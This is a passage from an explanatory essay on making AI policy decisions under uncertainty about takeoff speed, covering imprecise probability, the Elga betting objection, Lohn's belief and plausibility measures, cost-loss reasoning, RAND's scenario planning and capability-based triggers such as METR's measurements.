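Forecasters who can't choose between first-year chances of 1/100 and 1/1,000 could decline to choose, on the view that thin evidence supports a range of probabilities but no single figure within it. In 2010 the philosopher James M. Joyce defended a version of this idea, known as imprecise probability. He represents a person's opinion as a set of probability functions, much like a committee whose members each have precise views. New evidence changes every member's view by the usual rules, and the person holds a definite opinion only where all the members agree. With the first-year chances above, the members' estimates of the chance of success within 20 years would range from 1.8% to 11%. They would agree that success is less likely than not, but not on whether the chance is above 5%.

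A forecaster can spread probability over takeoff lengths from a week to thirty years and still give each length an exact probability. Joyce's approach instead lets the probabilities themselves be uncertain. It also distinguishes the two coins, since a person would give exactly 50% for the fair one and a range for the other.

A standard objection, which the philosopher Adam Elga made in the same year, is that people with such ranges can turn down free money. Suppose someone's probability that takeoff will last less than three years runs from 3% to 67%, the figures that two different priors gave earlier. A bookmaker offers two bets, one after the other:

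| | Takeoff under three years | Takeoff three years or longer |
|---|---|---|
| First bet | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Second bet | Win $15 | Lose $10 |

The first bet is worth taking if the probability is below 60%, and the second if it is above 40%, so anyone with a single probability will take at least one of them. But the range includes probabilities at which each bet is unfavorable, so a person who uses the range may reasonably refuse the first bet and then the second, even though taking both would have guaranteed a profit of $5.

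A defender can answer that anyone who knows both bets are coming should consider them together, and that every member of the committee would accept the pair. But governments often make decisions one at a time. A government could refuse to prepare for a fast takeoff because it might be unlikely, then refuse to prepare for a slow one for the same reason, and end up prepared for neither.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a related method for policymakers. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that nobody has seen, the evidence supports a star on one side out of six, which Lohn calls Belief. It rules out only the two blank sides, so a star remains possible on four out of six, which he calls Plausibility. The difference between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three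 visible sides has a star, but that answer wouldn't show that half the die was hidden.

Lohn suggests that experts divide their certainty into three parts: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. A 25% probability could then mean 25% certainty that it will and 75% that it won't, or 0.1% certainty that it will, 0.3% that it won't, and 99.6% ignorance. The two cases would lead to very different decisions about how much to spend on research. But experts who can't justify one number may find it no easier to justify three, so the method is more useful for showing ignorance than for reducing it.

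### Decisions that need no forecast of speed

A range can still be enough to settle a decision. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* if takeoff is fast. It is worth buying if the probability of a fast takeoff is greater than *C*/*L*. If the range is 3% to 67%, a precaution that costs a hundredth of the loss is worth buying throughout the range. A better forecast would help only if the answer changed within the range, as it does for a precaution that costs half the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor's rule is much stricter because it requires a policy to do some good even when the risk is negligible, so the policy's other benefits must justify its cost. The cheaper precaution might fail that test even if everyone agreed that a fast takeoff had at least a 3% chance.

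In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the research organisation RAND recommends planning for several scenarios. It points out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to handle without preparation. RAND wants governments to plan for AI in the same way and to include scenarios in which it advances very quickly. It also recommends asking how a decision would change the outcome, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a particular policy would make it more or less likely.

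Scenario planning avoids arguments about whether a probability is 5% or 10%, but it still relies on judgements of probability. Planners can't prepare for everything, so they have to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to spend money on. They need only a rough judgement, and they should state it openly. Planners who cover takeoffs of two years and ten years but leave out two weeks are implicitly judging how likely a two-week takeoff is.

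Planners can also decide in advance to act when a measurement reaches a certain level. RAND's examples are AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that carries out more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume slow progress. RAND would base safety measures on what AI can do, and help for workers on what happens to jobs. Anthropic's threshold for progress at twice its earlier pace similarly doesn't require the company to predict when it will reach that pace.

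METR tried to measure that pace, but its result was too uncertain to establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. A company therefore needs a rule for doubtful cases, such as acting once the threshold has more likely than not been reached. This rule also uses a probability, though one based on far more evidence than any forecast of the whole takeoff.

METR also took twelve weeks from starting the work to publishing its assessment. If takeoff lasts several years, a government or company could measure the pace many times and adjust its response, but a two-week takeoff could be over before the first result arrived. A trigger thus depends on a loose forecast that there will be time to act after the warning. RAND warns that yearly assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly, and recommends tracking many indicators continuously. Setting the threshold lower would also give people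 more time, but cause more false alarms.
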